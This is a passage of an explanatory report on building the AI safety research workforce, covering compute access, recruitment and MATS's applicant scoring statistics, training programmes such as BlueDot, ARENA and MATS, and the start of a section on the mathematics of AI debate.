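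Some questions can be studied only on particular models, even if open-weight models become equally capable. To find out whether OpenAI's safeguards work, researchers have to test OpenAI's own product, including the filters around the model. Researchers who study how a model changes during training need a developer that releases its training data and intermediate versions as well as the final model, as the non-profit Ai2 has done with OLMo.

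The average lag may also understate how far behind outsiders are. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, and open-weight models take another four months to match it, outsiders without special access are seven months behind the company's own staff. The gap may vary by ability, so researchers should compare models on the behaviour they are studying before relying on the four-month figure.

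The strongest open-weight models also need a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 11 GPUs with 96 gigabytes of memory each, and in practice perhaps 16. A full Gateway award would cover 26 days on those 16 GPUs. A group with only one or two GPUs must use much smaller models, and may be well over four months behind.

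## Recruiting and selecting people

Most newcomers reach AI safety research through a student group, an open call for applicants, or a move from another career. Programmes now receive far more applications than they can accept, so they have to use a form, a CV and perhaps a test to predict who will do good research.

### Student groups

VAISI, a student group at the University of Virginia, invited newcomers to a meeting with dinner on 26 August 2026. Students then had until 6 September to apply for its two introductory programmes, one on AI safety and one on AI policy. VAISI calls both fellowships, but they are not research posts.

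The non-profit Kairos, founded in 2024, supports groups like this one. Open Philanthropy used to pay student organisers itself, but in July 2025 it handed the work over, as Kairos' *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* explains. Pathfinder gives organisers money and a more experienced organiser as a mentor. A group with no legal status gets a payment card with a spending limit, so students don't have to take the group's budget into their own bank accounts. Applicants for autumn 2026 spent about an hour on a form and recorded themselves answering two questions, according to Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder Fall '26!*

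In 2026 Kairos raised $50 million from Coefficient Giving to cover two years. Only part of the money will reach student groups, because it also pays for a research programme, career workshops and an incubator for new organisations. Pathfinder has grown from 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. Across all its programmes, Kairos has identified about 80 former participants who now work full time in AI safety.

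Kairos now estimates that the participants it rates highest need five to nine months to start doing useful work, down from its earlier estimate of one to three years. The new estimate covers only these people, and some of the fastest left university to start sooner. Leaving early may suit a future engineer, but it makes an academic career harder for someone who could have become a supervisor. Kairos had three staff in January 2026 and wants 18 by the end of the year. One reader of its announcement worried that it was starting too many new things at once.

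### Open calls

An open call can reach people who have never met anyone in the field. Kairos runs SPAR, a part-time remote programme in which newcomers work on a mentor's project for three months. For spring 2026, SPAR advertised more than 130 projects. Mentors read applications as they arrived, so people who applied early had an advantage.

A later round drew 6,000 applications, up from 2,400 six months before, and Kairos expected to accept well over 500 people, or about one in 12. It thinks many of the extra applications were weak, though the number of strong ones also rose. Reading all 6,000 at ten minutes each would take one person 25 weeks of full-time work. If each application took two hours to write, the 5,500 or so unsuccessful ones took about 11,000 hours. Many research fellowships are even harder to get into. Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* puts their acceptance rates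 below 3%, based on her unpublished research.

### Mid-career entry

Job advertisements also bring in people who had not planned to change field. A grantmaking professional who commented on *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines* had been vaguely aware of AI safety for years before a Coefficient Giving vacancy on LinkedIn prompted them to take it seriously and complete a BlueDot course.

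In the 2026 study based on 25 interviews, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience described entering AI safety as their most complicated career change. At least three people had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting a family. Nine candidates did not know which qualifications or activities employers cared about, and seven came to feel they couldn't keep trying. Three got a transition grant or a paid fellowship, and five started their own projects. The study included both people who had found jobs and people still looking, so these numbers are not a success rate.

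Some experienced people may also face prejudice. One reader of the study, who had worked in public health for more than 20 years, mostly in government, had heard from several people that former officials are too rigid for AI safety work. Yet the governance employers Teichman interviewed wanted direct experience of government. An organiser who needs people with that experience should say so in the advertisement and ask a former official to help judge the applications.

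One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US scheme for recruiting graduates into government. Candidates took one national assessment, which every federal agency recognised, and those who passed got two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety has many employers and no central authority, but several institutes could agree to accept the same work test, so that applicants wouldn't have to take a separate one for each.

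### How MATS chose its fellows in summer 2026

MATS places about 120 fellows with 100 mentors in each cohort. Mentors mostly reviewed their own applicants until the summer 2026 cohort, when MATS first reviewed them centrally. MATS (2026) evaluated the new process in 31 unsigned analyses dated 10 May 2026, which an AI coding assistant apparently helped to produce. Several of the written summaries contradict the tables beside them, and it is safer to rely on the tables.

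MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that the share of applicants with only a bachelor's degree grew, but its table shows a fall from 44% to 35% over five cohorts. The table also seems to show that the share with doctorates fell from 28% to 8% in one cohort, but the figures for 2026 add up to only 75%, so a quarter of the applicants are missing and the fall may not be real.

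About 2,200 people applied to MATS in summer 2026. They first described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks, such as policy or "empirical" research, which mostly means experiments on AI models. A language model screened out people who clearly fell short and suggested mentors who might suit the others. Language models then graded the remaining applications against written criteria, and on the empirical track MATS combined the grades into one score. According to the overview, about 600 people with the highest scores then applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked the applicants they wanted, and MATS made about 120 offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

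That is an acceptance rate of 5.4%. Ryan Kidd of MATS has given rates of 33% for summer 2022 and 4.3% for summer 2025. The 2025 rate rises to about 7% excluding applicants who did not finish every stage, which is probably the closer comparison with 2026.

MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* sets out the scoring formula:

Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

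Technical execution = 0.50 × machine learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

The relevance multiplier is 1.0 if an applicant's research experience directly matches the work of the mentors they chose, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The final score runs from 0 to 4.

Assuming that each grade also runs from 0 to 4, a hypothetical physicist gets 4 for research skills, 1 for machine learning engineering, 3 for software engineering, 4 for mathematics and 3 for soft skills. Her technical execution score is 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.20 × 4 = 2.2. Her final score depends heavily on how relevant the graders consider her research.

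| Relevance | Research skills (half of the score) | Technical execution (35%) | Soft skills (15%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, 1.0 | 0.50 × 4.0 = 2.00 | 0.35 × 2.2 = 0.77 | 0.15 × 3 = 0.45 | 3.22 |
| Adjacent, 0.85 | 0.50 × 3.4 = 1.70 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 2.92 |
| Distant, 0.60 | 0.50 × 2.4 = 1.20 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 2.42 |

Empirical applicants who reached mentors scored about 2.46 on average. The physicist would score far above that with direct relevance and just below it with distant relevance. With distant relevance, even full marks for technical execution would raise her score only to 3.05. The multiplier helps mentors who need someone to start quickly, but it disadvantages good researchers from other fields.

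### How well the score predicted mentors' choices

MATS measured the score's accuracy with a statistic called the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked has a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a score that always put the ranked applicant first would give 1.

Suppose mentors ranked two applicants, who had scores of 3.1 and 2.4, and four others went unranked, with scores of 2.8, 2.2, 1.5 and 1.2. Pairing each ranked applicant with each unranked one gives eight pairs. The applicant with 3.1 scores higher than all four unranked applicants, and the one with 2.4 scores higher than three, so the AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. If the two lowest scorers are left out because they never reached a mentor, the ranked applicants score higher in three of the four remaining pairs, and the AUC falls to 0.75,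 although nobody's score has changed.

The real figures differ for the same reason. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for all 1,683 applicants on the empirical track and 0.68 for the 791 who reached mentors. Both groups include the same 147 people whom mentors ranked. The two figures imply that a ranked applicant outscored someone who never reached a mentor about 93% of the time. But mentors couldn't rank people they never saw, often because of a low score, so 0.68 is the fairer figure. The score was of some help to mentors, but in about a third of pairs of one ranked and one unranked applicant, the unranked applicant had the higher score.

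The 791 all come from one track, but the overview gives a total of about 600 for the whole third stage. MATS let in more than 100 people with low scores through other routes, which may explain part of the difference. The table below divides the empirical applicants into fifths by score.

| Fifth of applicants | Number | Reached mentors | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 336 | 16% | 1% |
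| Second | 337 | 30% | 3% |
| Middle | 337 | 31% | 3% |
| Fourth | 335 | 58% | 8% |
| Highest | 338 | Nearly 100% | 29% |

About 260 applicants from the lowest three fifths reached mentors, who ranked 22 of them, or 15% of everyone they ranked, although the accompanying text says this group "essentially never" reaches mentors. The table also shows only 97 ranked people in the whole top fifth, but the text gives the top tenth of applicants a 60–70% chance of being ranked, which would mean at least 101 in that tenth alone.

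MATS chose the weights in the formula by judgment, and their exact values seem to matter little. Among 480 applicants with complete grades, MATS got an AUC of 0.674 with its own weights and 0.675 when all five grades counted equally. Weights fitted to the data gave 0.71, though fitted weights often do worse on new applicants. The fitted formula gave no weight to machine learning engineering, the physicist's weakest subject. An overall score is also a compromise, because mentors want different things. According to the MATS overview, mentors who study the inner workings of models valued mathematics and research skills, while those working on oversight valued software engineering and soft skills.

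Other information added a little to the main score's predictive power. About half of the 791 took a test of research taste, meaning judgment about which questions are worth pursuing and how to pursue them. Mentors ranked 26% of those who took it and 11% of those who did not, according to MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* Those who took the test already had higher scores, so the test does not account for the whole difference. Adding the first part of the test to the main score raised the AUC by 0.05 in MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, but the confidence interval just included zero.

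The language model was very permissive in recommending matches with individual mentors. MATS's *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* reports that the model recommended 97.7% of the matches that mentors later made, but only 3.0% of its recommendations led to a match. A programme could use such advice to remove clearly unsuitable matches, but not to choose among the rest.

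### A coding test that predicted admission but not ratings

Mentors' rankings show whom they wanted, not who did good work. When MATS did the analysis, it had no ratings of the summer 2026 fellows, but it did have ratings for earlier cohorts, whose applicants had taken a standard coding test. After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS planned to screen more applicants for software engineering ability. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' test results with whether they were admitted and how mentors later rated them.

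| Cohort | AUC for admission | Fellows with test results and ratings | Correlation between test and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 |
| 9 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 |

The test predicted admission, partly because reviewers could see its results. Its correlations with mentors' ratings were near zero, which means that scores were little guide to the ratings. MATS concludes that it should drop the test or give it less weight. That may well be right, but the correlations do not prove that the test is useless, because mentors rated only the people who got in.

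The people admitted tended to have good test results, so differences in those results could explain less of the variation in their ratings. Statisticians call this range restriction. If the true correlation among all applicants is 0.4, test results account for 16% of the variation in performance (0.4 squared) and everything else accounts for 84%. If admission halves the spread of test results, their contribution falls to a quarter, from 16 parts to 4, while the other 84 parts stay the same. Test results then account for 4 parts in 88, or 4.5%, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.21 (the square root of 4.5%).

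Seventy fellows are too few to reliably distinguish an effect of 0.21 from zero, because the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.02 to 0.43. Researchers would need about 170 fellows for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, which is more than any single MATS cohort includes.

However, the three cohorts together have 198 fellows, and their combined correlation is about −0.09, with an interval from −0.23 to +0.06. That interval excludes 0.21, so either the test is less useful than the example assumes, or something besides range restriction has lowered the correlation.

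A likely explanation is that applicants could make up for a poor test result. MATS judged them on several qualities, so a weak programmer usually needed an unusual strength elsewhere to get in. The weaker programmers among the fellows would then tend to have better research records or stronger motivation, and mentors might rate them just as highly. The separate ratings fit this explanation, since fellows with better test results got lower ratings for commitment to the programme's mission in all three cohorts (correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14). It seems more likely that MATS admitted some weaker programmers because they cared a great deal about AI risk than that skill at programming makes people care less about it.

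The ratings are also a rough measure of performance. One MATS mentor wrote that they gave 7s and 8s out of 10 to people they were excited about, and felt bad about giving anyone a higher score unless it was clearly justified. The MATS overview reports that fellows' ratings for skill, research, knowledge and commitment are mostly correlated, so each may reflect the mentor's general impression of the fellow.

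The coding test may find some capable people whom the main score misses, though the numbers are tiny. In summer 2026, MATS let 14 people through to mentors because of their test results, and mentors ranked five of them, according to MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* Mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest scorers who had got through in the normal way.

The main score also has little support from outside evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI, which jointly take some MATS fellows, gave 87 applicants a five-hour engineering task. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports that results on this task had a correlation of 0.05 with the main score and 0.15 with the coding test. Both confidence intervals include zero, and all 87 applicants had already passed several rounds of selection, so range restriction affects these results too.

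Even together, the application data were of limited use in predicting mentors' ratings. In MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, they explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in the three cohorts, although the paper's text puts the figure below 25%. The 34% and 26% figures are probably too high, because with seven pieces of information and only 67 fellows, chance alone would explain about 11%.

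MATS gave the coding test less weight in summer 2026, so test scores probably vary more within that cohort, and its ratings should provide a fairer trial of the test. The comparison with earlier cohorts won't be exact, because MATS also changed the test.

### Research skill or concern about risk

Predicting mentors' ratings better is worthwhile only if mentors value the right things. Kidd has written that fellows' technical ability has consistently increased, as measured by mentors' ratings, coding results and later jobs. The MATS overview, however, found that average ratings barely changed over four cohorts. The mentors changed as well, so neither claim settles whether fellows improved.

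A critic told Kidd that the typical fellow had become worse, and that half the fellows could not explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd rejected this, but agreed that mentors increasingly want people who can carry out experiments well and are less concerned with strategy. He considers this change an improvement. The critic replied that large employers want such people, and that a programme which serves those employers will neglect future leaders.

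MATS asks applicants to rank AI risks and compares their rankings with its own priorities. In the MATS analysis, adding this comparison to the main score raised the AUC from 0.68 to 0.71, though the confidence interval for the increase included zero. Applicants can learn which answers a programme prefers, so a high mark may reflect preparation more than conviction. Asking them to criticise a safety argument they agree with might work better, because it is harder to rehearse.

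### What a rejection shows

A score that only weakly predicts performance can still raise a cohort's average performance when a programme is very selective. If a programme takes the top 5% of applicants by a score that has a correlation of 0.4 with later performance, its fellows will on average perform about 0.8 standard deviations better than the average applicant would. With a correlation of 0.2, the gain is about 0.4 standard deviations. (In a bell-shaped distribution, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.)

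The same score is nearly useless for choosing between two similar applicants. If their scores differ by a fifth of a standard deviation and the correlation is 0.4, the higher scorer will do better only about 52% of the time. People who were narrowly rejected therefore make a good comparison group for evaluating the programme later.

LawrenceC's *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (2023) argues that newcomers take rejection too seriously. The author, who was working at the Alignment Research Center, had twice applied for an OpenAI internship without getting an interview. A workshop organiser had also told him that he was probably not good enough at mathematics. His colleague Beth Barnes never got an interview for an internship at a big technology company, and went on to run the centre's project for testing AI models. Such stories show that early rejections can be wrong,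 but not how often, because they leave out people who gave up or who tried again and failed.

In late 2024 a reviewer of LawrenceC's essay thought its argument had become more relevant because more people wanted to enter the field, experienced researchers had less time to assess them, and programmes relied more on simple rules. MATS's central score is one such rule. Rejected applicants have some reason to try again, since the MATS overview found that returning applicants do better than first-timers, mainly by getting past the early stages. They may have improved, or more capable applicants may be more likely to reapply.

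Selection errors matter less when programmes judge applicants independently. Suppose a capable applicant has a 20% chance of getting into each of five programmes. The chance of at least one offer is 67% if the programmes decide independently, but only 20% if they all rely on the same assessment. The shared work test suggested for mid-career applicants has this drawback, which also matters for Talent Commons, a database Kairos is building so that organisations can share information about applicants and programme participants. Candidates can see their own profiles, add to them or leave the database. To limit the damage from a mistaken judgment, organisations could share work samples and references but keep their scores and rejections private.

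### Doctoral admission

Universities also choose doctoral students on little evidence. In the first round of admission to Berkeley's doctorate in AI, reviewers are supposed to spend only around ten minutes on each application, according to LawrenceC. A mistake matters much more than in a fellowship, because a MATS mentor who chooses badly has a few difficult months, while a professor has usually agreed to supervise a student for four to six years and may have only one place to offer that year.

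Research on American MD-PhD programmes, which train doctors to do research as well, gives little reason to trust the usual selection measures. Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) analysed survey data from 4,659 people, counting an AUC of 0.70 as the lowest acceptable result. They found that none of the measures from students' applications predicted how they did in the programme, how much research they did later or where they worked. The result was the same when they compared only the top and bottom fifths. But everyone in the data had already been admitted, so range restriction could hide some of the measures' value. A computer science department may also need different skills from those an MD-PhD programme needs.

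A professor can judge a candidate much better by working with them first than by reading their application. The professor could mentor the candidate in a summer fellowship, which ends before most doctoral applications are due in the winter. But LawrenceC warns that someone who does badly in one research job may do well in another that looks similar. Trial projects should be paid, or they will favour candidates who can afford to work for nothing.

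A doctoral training centre can further reduce the risk from a poor match between student and supervisor, because another of its supervisors may be able to take over. In an ordinary department with one AI safety professor, the student would probably have to change subject or leave.

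## Teaching people to do research

Newcomers to AI safety can train for between six days and six years. The table compares the reading course described in BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a London boot camp run by ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator), the MATS fellowship under its winter 2027 terms, and a five-year doctorate. The hours are based on six hours of work a day at the boot camp, and 40 hours a week for 45 weeks a year on the doctorate.

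| Training | Length | Hours | What participants produce | Cost or pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot reading course | 6 days or 6 weeks | 30 | Short written exercises | Free |
| ARENA boot camp | 5 weeks | About 150 | Working code and a one-week project | Travel, housing and meals paid, but no stipend |
| MATS fellowship | 10–12 weeks, and usually 6–12 months more | 400–480 before the extension | Research plan, presentation and often a paper | $19,200 stipend and $24,000 for computing, plus housing, food and travel |
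| Doctorate | 5 years | About 9,000 | Thesis and usually several papers | About $400,000 in all, with tuition and fees of $30,000 a year |

### Courses and boot camps

BlueDot Impact's course has six units. In each, participants read and write for two to three hours, then discuss the material with about eight others on a two-hour video call led by someone who knows the field. They learn how researchers train models to behave well, test them for dangerous abilities, examine their inner workings and contain models they don't trust. According to BlueDot's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, those who want to try research can then spend 25 hours on a small project, such as reproducing a published result, with a one-hour group meeting each week and a published write-up at the end.

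BlueDot used to include the project in the course. Half the participants in the June 2024 round submitted one, and judges rated 56% of those projects as high quality, so 28% of all participants produced high-quality projects. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that participants learned the material well, but that most had only gone from "poor" to "okay" at telling good research ideas from bad ones. That is reasonable for a short course, but it makes a certificate weak evidence that someone can do research.

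A boot camp teaches people to build and test models themselves. At ARENA, most days start with a lecture, then participants work through programming exercises in pairs and call a teaching assistant when they are stuck. The optional first week covers the basics of neural networks. In the second, participants build a small language model and study its inner workings. The third covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and the fourth covers evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. Participants spend the last week on their own project, and ARENA encourages them to reproduce a published paper.

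On average, the 26 people who finished the course in June 2026 rated their skill in reinforcement learning at 3.0 out of 10 beforehand and 6.0 afterwards, and their skill in evaluations at 3.7 beforehand and 7.3 afterwards. These are self-ratings, not test results. Some got only about halfway through the interpretability exercises, and around ten criticised the lectures, mostly for going too fast.

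Participants estimated that learning the four weeks of taught material on their own would have taken 9.6 weeks. Reinforcement learning would have taken 3.3 weeks but evaluations only 1.3, so an organiser short of teaching staff could leave evaluations for private study. However, many people might never finish on their own. *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* reports that participants in TARA, a part-time course that uses ARENA's material, estimated their chance of completing it independently at 41.8% on average.

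ML4Good runs eight-day residential boot camps, with one track for technical work and another for governance and strategy. It has put the average cost at about €30,000 for around 20 people, or €1,500 each. ARENA describes its cost per participant as relatively low because it pays no stipends, but gives no figure.

### How the MATS fellowship works

MATS, LASR Labs and ERA all run research fellowships. LASR Labs runs a 13-week fellowship in London and ERA runs one in Cambridge each summer, according to the personal website *Programs Directory*. MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort is unusually well documented. Its 63 fellows worked with about 20 mentors from 8 January to 15 March 2024.

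Most mentors shaped their fellows' projects, and some assigned a topic or offered a list of them. Mentors met their fellows at least once a week. Fellows reported a median of two hours of contact a week. The average was three hours because some mentors gave much more time.

One mentor, Neel Nanda, tested people before accepting them. Thirty trainees took his remote course on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and then worked in pairs on a two-week research project. He chose 10 of them for the fellowship, based mainly on those projects. The other 20 worked for weeks without getting a place.

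Supervision varies a good deal between programs and mentors. MATS's *Autumn 2026* promises at least an hour a week with a mentor, and two or three hours are common at the Alignment Research Center. One biosecurity mentor offers half an hour on Mondays and Thursdays and warns that he will not debug code. Anthropic's mentors present possible projects at the start, and fellows try them out for about a week before stating their preferences.

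Halfway through the winter 2023–24 programme, every fellow had to submit a research plan. Each plan described a way AI could cause serious harm, explained how the research might reduce that danger, and listed the work to be done. Ten former fellows marked the plans, and the median score was 76 out of 100. Many fellows also reused parts of their plans in grant applications.

The programme ended with a two-day symposium at which each fellow gave a ten-minute talk. The audience scored the talks on content, motivation and style, and the average was 86 out of 100. Since the audience included other fellows and MATS staff, that score was probably generous. MATS now has fellows present posters at the symposium, which lets visitors spend longer asking them about details.

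#### The extension

Ten weeks is seldom enough to finish a paper. Of the 50 fellows who applied to continue in spring 2024, MATS accepted 36 for a further four months. According to MATS, almost all of them wanted to continue because they had only just begun to make progress. About 75% eventually published something, counting blog posts and code. In one place MATS says that 57% of the whole group published peer-reviewed papers, but in another it says that 57% of those who published anything did, which would be about 43% of the group.

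In 2024, MATS fellows generally had to raise outside money for the extension. MATS now funds it and has lengthened it to between six and twelve months. In January 2026, MATS said that about 75% of fellows continue into the extension, and it later put the share at over 80%. The average fellow therefore spends more time in the extension than in the main programme.

Pay has also risen. MATS had cut the stipend from $40 to $30 an hour for winter 2023–24, after former fellows said they would have taken part for an average of $13.50 an hour. That survey could not include people who had not applied because the pay was too low. The cut paid for about 18 extra places. The extension now pays $7,680 a month, or $48 an hour on the same basis. A fellow who starts on MATS's announced winter 2027 terms and stays for a 12-month extension at that rate would receive about $111,000 in stipends. Computing, housing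 and staff would cost extra.

### What research managers add

A research manager helps fellows plan their work and tells their mentors about problems. MATS used to offer fellows optional coaching, but the coaches did not normally meet the mentors, and two fellows with the same mentor could have different coaches. In autumn 2023, MATS tried a different arrangement with one mentor, Ethan Perez. A staff member met each of his fellows every week and asked how their project was going, what was holding it up, how much computing power they needed, and whether they had any feedback for him. Perez then received a written summary. He thought these notes gave him almost all the value of his individual check-ins, and MATS extended the arrangement to most of the next cohort.

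Fellows are sometimes reluctant to admit a problem to their mentor, who will help decide whether they can continue. A manager can raise it for them. In winter 2023–24, one mentor switched from group to individual meetings after fellows told the manager they would prefer that. Managers can also take over work that needs no technical expertise, such as explaining what a research plan should contain.

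MATS asked fellows and mentors how large a grant they would have wanted instead of the manager's help. Fellows gave a median of $1,000 and an average of $1,711, and mentors gave a median of $3,000 and an average of about $5,900. The answers add up to about $184,000, which would pay for six managers if each cost $30,000 for the ten weeks. But a few high answers account for much of the total. If each of the 56 fellows and roughly 15 mentors had given their group's median answer, the total would have been about $101,000, enough for three managers.

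Two other answers are hard to reconcile. The median fellow reported accomplishing 10% more because of the manager, but gaining only ten productive hours, which is 2.5% of a 400-hour programme. Managers may have helped mainly by steering fellows away from poor ideas, or fellows may have been guessing. Since nobody had to pay for the service, the answers are better evidence that fellows liked it than of how much it was worth.

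Only 7% of fellows thought their mentor would have given them better support than their manager did in the same time. All the mentors who answered said they could have done some of the manager's work, but 57% said they probably would not have found the time. This is a strong argument for hiring managers where mentors are scarce. Managers don't replace mentors, however, and 40% of the mentors who had a manager wanted that person to have more research experience.

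### Obstacles before and after

MATS asked fellows at the start and end of its winter 2023–24 programme what stood between them and a successful career in AI safety research. At the end, fewer named a lack of mentors, collaborators or experience with a particular line of research. The number who had trouble writing grant proposals also fell sharply. At the start, 69% felt unconfident or very unconfident about submitting a proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident or very confident.

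Much of this training was specific to one funder. MATS had designed the research plan around the Long-Term Future Fund's application form, and one of the fund's grantmakers ran a workshop on how it made decisions. Of the 42 fellows who applied to the fund for the extension, 30 were successful. The same preparation might help less with a government research council.

More fellows named funding as an obstacle at the end of the programme than at the start, perhaps because their stipends were about to run out. Fewer named a lack of publications, but it was still the most common obstacle, at over 60%. A fellowship can introduce someone to collaborators within days, but a paper takes longer because it has to go through experiments, writing and review.

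### What universities can teach

University courses can test what people have learned more strictly than most of these programmes do. BlueDot participants can mark their own comprehension exercises, ARENA relies on self-ratings, and MATS fellows receive marks from former fellows and colleagues. York's doctoral centre for safe AI assesses its students individually and in groups.

A university without a doctoral centre could offer a one-term course. ARENA's 150 hours of material would take about 12 hours a week over a 12-week term. The department could add an exam in which students find the fault in an unfamiliar experiment, which would test understanding better than asking how confident they feel. The department would have to revise the course often, because ARENA finds that some of its material goes out of date within months. A university that needs a year to approve changes should therefore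 put only lasting basics, such as statistics and experimental design, in the formal syllabus and let the lecturer choose the rest.

#### What takes longer than twelve weeks

A doctorate gives students time to learn how to choose a problem. In a fellowship, the mentor often does much of the choosing. Two of the groups recruiting MATS fellows for autumn 2026 state that mentors will set the overall direction of the project. This makes sense when time is short. Suppose an idea takes eight weeks to test and has an even chance of working. If it fails, a fellow on a ten-week programme has two weeks left, so a careful mentor will suggest something more likely to succeed. A doctoral student could test five such ideas in a 45-week year, and the chance that all five fail is about 3%.

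Failure also teaches students when to give up on a project and what they can still learn from it. MATS asked fellows to rate their ability to direct their own research on a scale of 1 to 10. A 5 meant they could recognise when they were stuck but might not find a better direction, and an 8 meant they could usually find and pursue good directions alone. The average rating rose by 1.35 points over the programme, less than half the distance from 5 to 8. Fellows' knowledge of the field's main research programmes rose more, by 1.93 points.

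Some questions also take several years to answer. A student who develops a way to detect deception in models could test it on each new generation, find out why it stops working, and change it. A fellow might show that the method works on one current model but leave before anyone learns whether it works on the next.

A long doctorate doesn't guarantee that students learn any of this, because a professor can choose every project for them or leave them without help for months. One MATS fellow wished they had had a research manager during their PhD. The two forms of training also complement each other. In winter 2023–24, 28% of fellows had a doctorate or were studying for one. A doctoral student who spends a summer at MATS can find collaborators and get frequent feedback, then return to a longer project.

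### How training goes wrong

A programme can put too many people on one fashionable topic. In MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort, 52% of presentations were on interpretability. MATS decided that it had supported too much mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out the exact calculations inside a model. It planned to move places to evaluations, methods for supervising very capable models, and ways of containing models that might misbehave. It had about 60 fellows in a field that it estimated at 500 technical researchers, so it worried that its choices could change what the whole field worked on.

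Organisers can foresee this problem because they know how many places each mentor has before the fellows arrive. They should not rely on participants' enthusiasm to correct it, because a subject's popularity with learners is weak evidence of how many more people it needs. At ARENA in 2026, nine of the 26 participants named interpretability as their favourite part of the course and only one named evaluations.

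Papers rushed for conferences are harder to spot. The main deadline for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, was 22 May 2024, only 19 weeks after MATS's winter fellows started. A deadline can keep a project focused, and MATS wants managers to help fellows plan around such dates. But fellows who badly need a publication may submit before checking a result properly. The warning signs are a broad claim based on one model, no comparison with a simpler method, and code that nobody outside the team has managed to run. Some ARENA participants asked for clearer teaching on such comparisons and on statistical significance, so not everyone arrives knowing how to do these checks. A programme could require another fellow to reproduce the main result before submission, even if that means missing the deadline.

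Mentors may also have no time for their fellows. Of the mentors MATS surveyed in winter 2023–24, 95% said an additional fellow would take time from their own projects. One remote fellow met their mentor only once a week, for 20 to 30 minutes, in the final two or three weeks and did most of the work alone. Contact usually falls further during the extension, and former fellows advise newcomers to plan for an absent mentor. Research managers can spot the problem early by recording cancelled meetings and drafts that go weeks without comments. If neither improves, the programme should find a second mentor or give the first one fewer fellows next time.

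Finally, graduates may move from one fellowship to another without getting closer to a job. Some of this movement is intended. BlueDot presents its course as preparation for ARENA and MATS, and ARENA counts places on MATS and LASR Labs among its graduates' successes. Eight of ARENA's 26 participants in 2026 came from AI safety work or another fellowship, and some may have needed the engineering skills ARENA teaches. But after the 2024 MATS extension, at least one fellow wondered whether joining MATS again was their best realistic option.

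When applicants have already completed a fellowship, a programme can check whether it would teach them something new by asking what they still could not do at the end and whether its own training covers that. Someone who has learned to run experiments may need a chance to choose the research question. If a second fellowship again supplies the project and the mentor, a doctorate or an ordinary job might teach them more.

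## Bringing in mathematics, philosophy, social science, law and policy

Most of the training described so far is for machine learning researchers, but some safety problems call for skills that take years to learn in another discipline. A mathematician can work out how much of an AI system's answer a person needs to check, and a philosopher can ask what it would mean for the system to want something. Funders have begun to pay for such work. The Alignment Project, for example, has given grants to economists. Organisers who want to recruit these specialists need to offer them problems that suit their skills and a way to make a career of working on them.

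### Mathematics: what a weak judge can check

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) asked how to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge. They proposed having two systems argue about the answer and a person choose the winner. If a lie is easier to expose than to defend, training the systems to win should make them honest.

They used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory a computer needs to solve them, to see how much debate could achieve in principle. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that reads the question and the debate, then answers yes or no. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. With more turns of debate, the same judge can settle harder questions.

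| Statements the judge hears | When the answer is yes | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | H(q) | P |
| One, from Alice | ∃x H(q, x) | NP |
| Two, from Alice and then Bob | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) | Σ₂P |
| A polynomial number, in turn | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃x means "there is a statement x", and ∀y means "for every reply y". In the third row, Alice wins if she can find a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

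Counting prime numbers shows how debate saves the judge work. Suppose Alice claims there are seven primes from 0 to 15, when there are six. She has to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to seven, so at least one is false, and Bob chooses a false one for the next round.

| Round | Alice's count for the lower half | Alice's count for the upper half | Bob challenges |
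|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–7: four (true) | 8–15: three (false) | 8–15 |
| 2 | 8–11: one (true) | 12–15: two (false) | 12–15 |
| 3 | 12–13: one (true) | 14–15: one (false) | 14–15 |
| 4 | 14: none (true) | 15: one (false) | 15 |

The judge only has to add small numbers and notice that 15 is 3 × 5. Doubling the range adds one round, so a debate about the first billion numbers takes about 30 rounds.

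Irving and his co-authors called these results "analogies only". They assumed perfect debaters with unlimited computing power, and wrote that only experiments could show whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. In their own experiment, the judge was a program that could see six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%, which is encouraging but isn't evidence of how human judges would perform.

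#### What later work repaired

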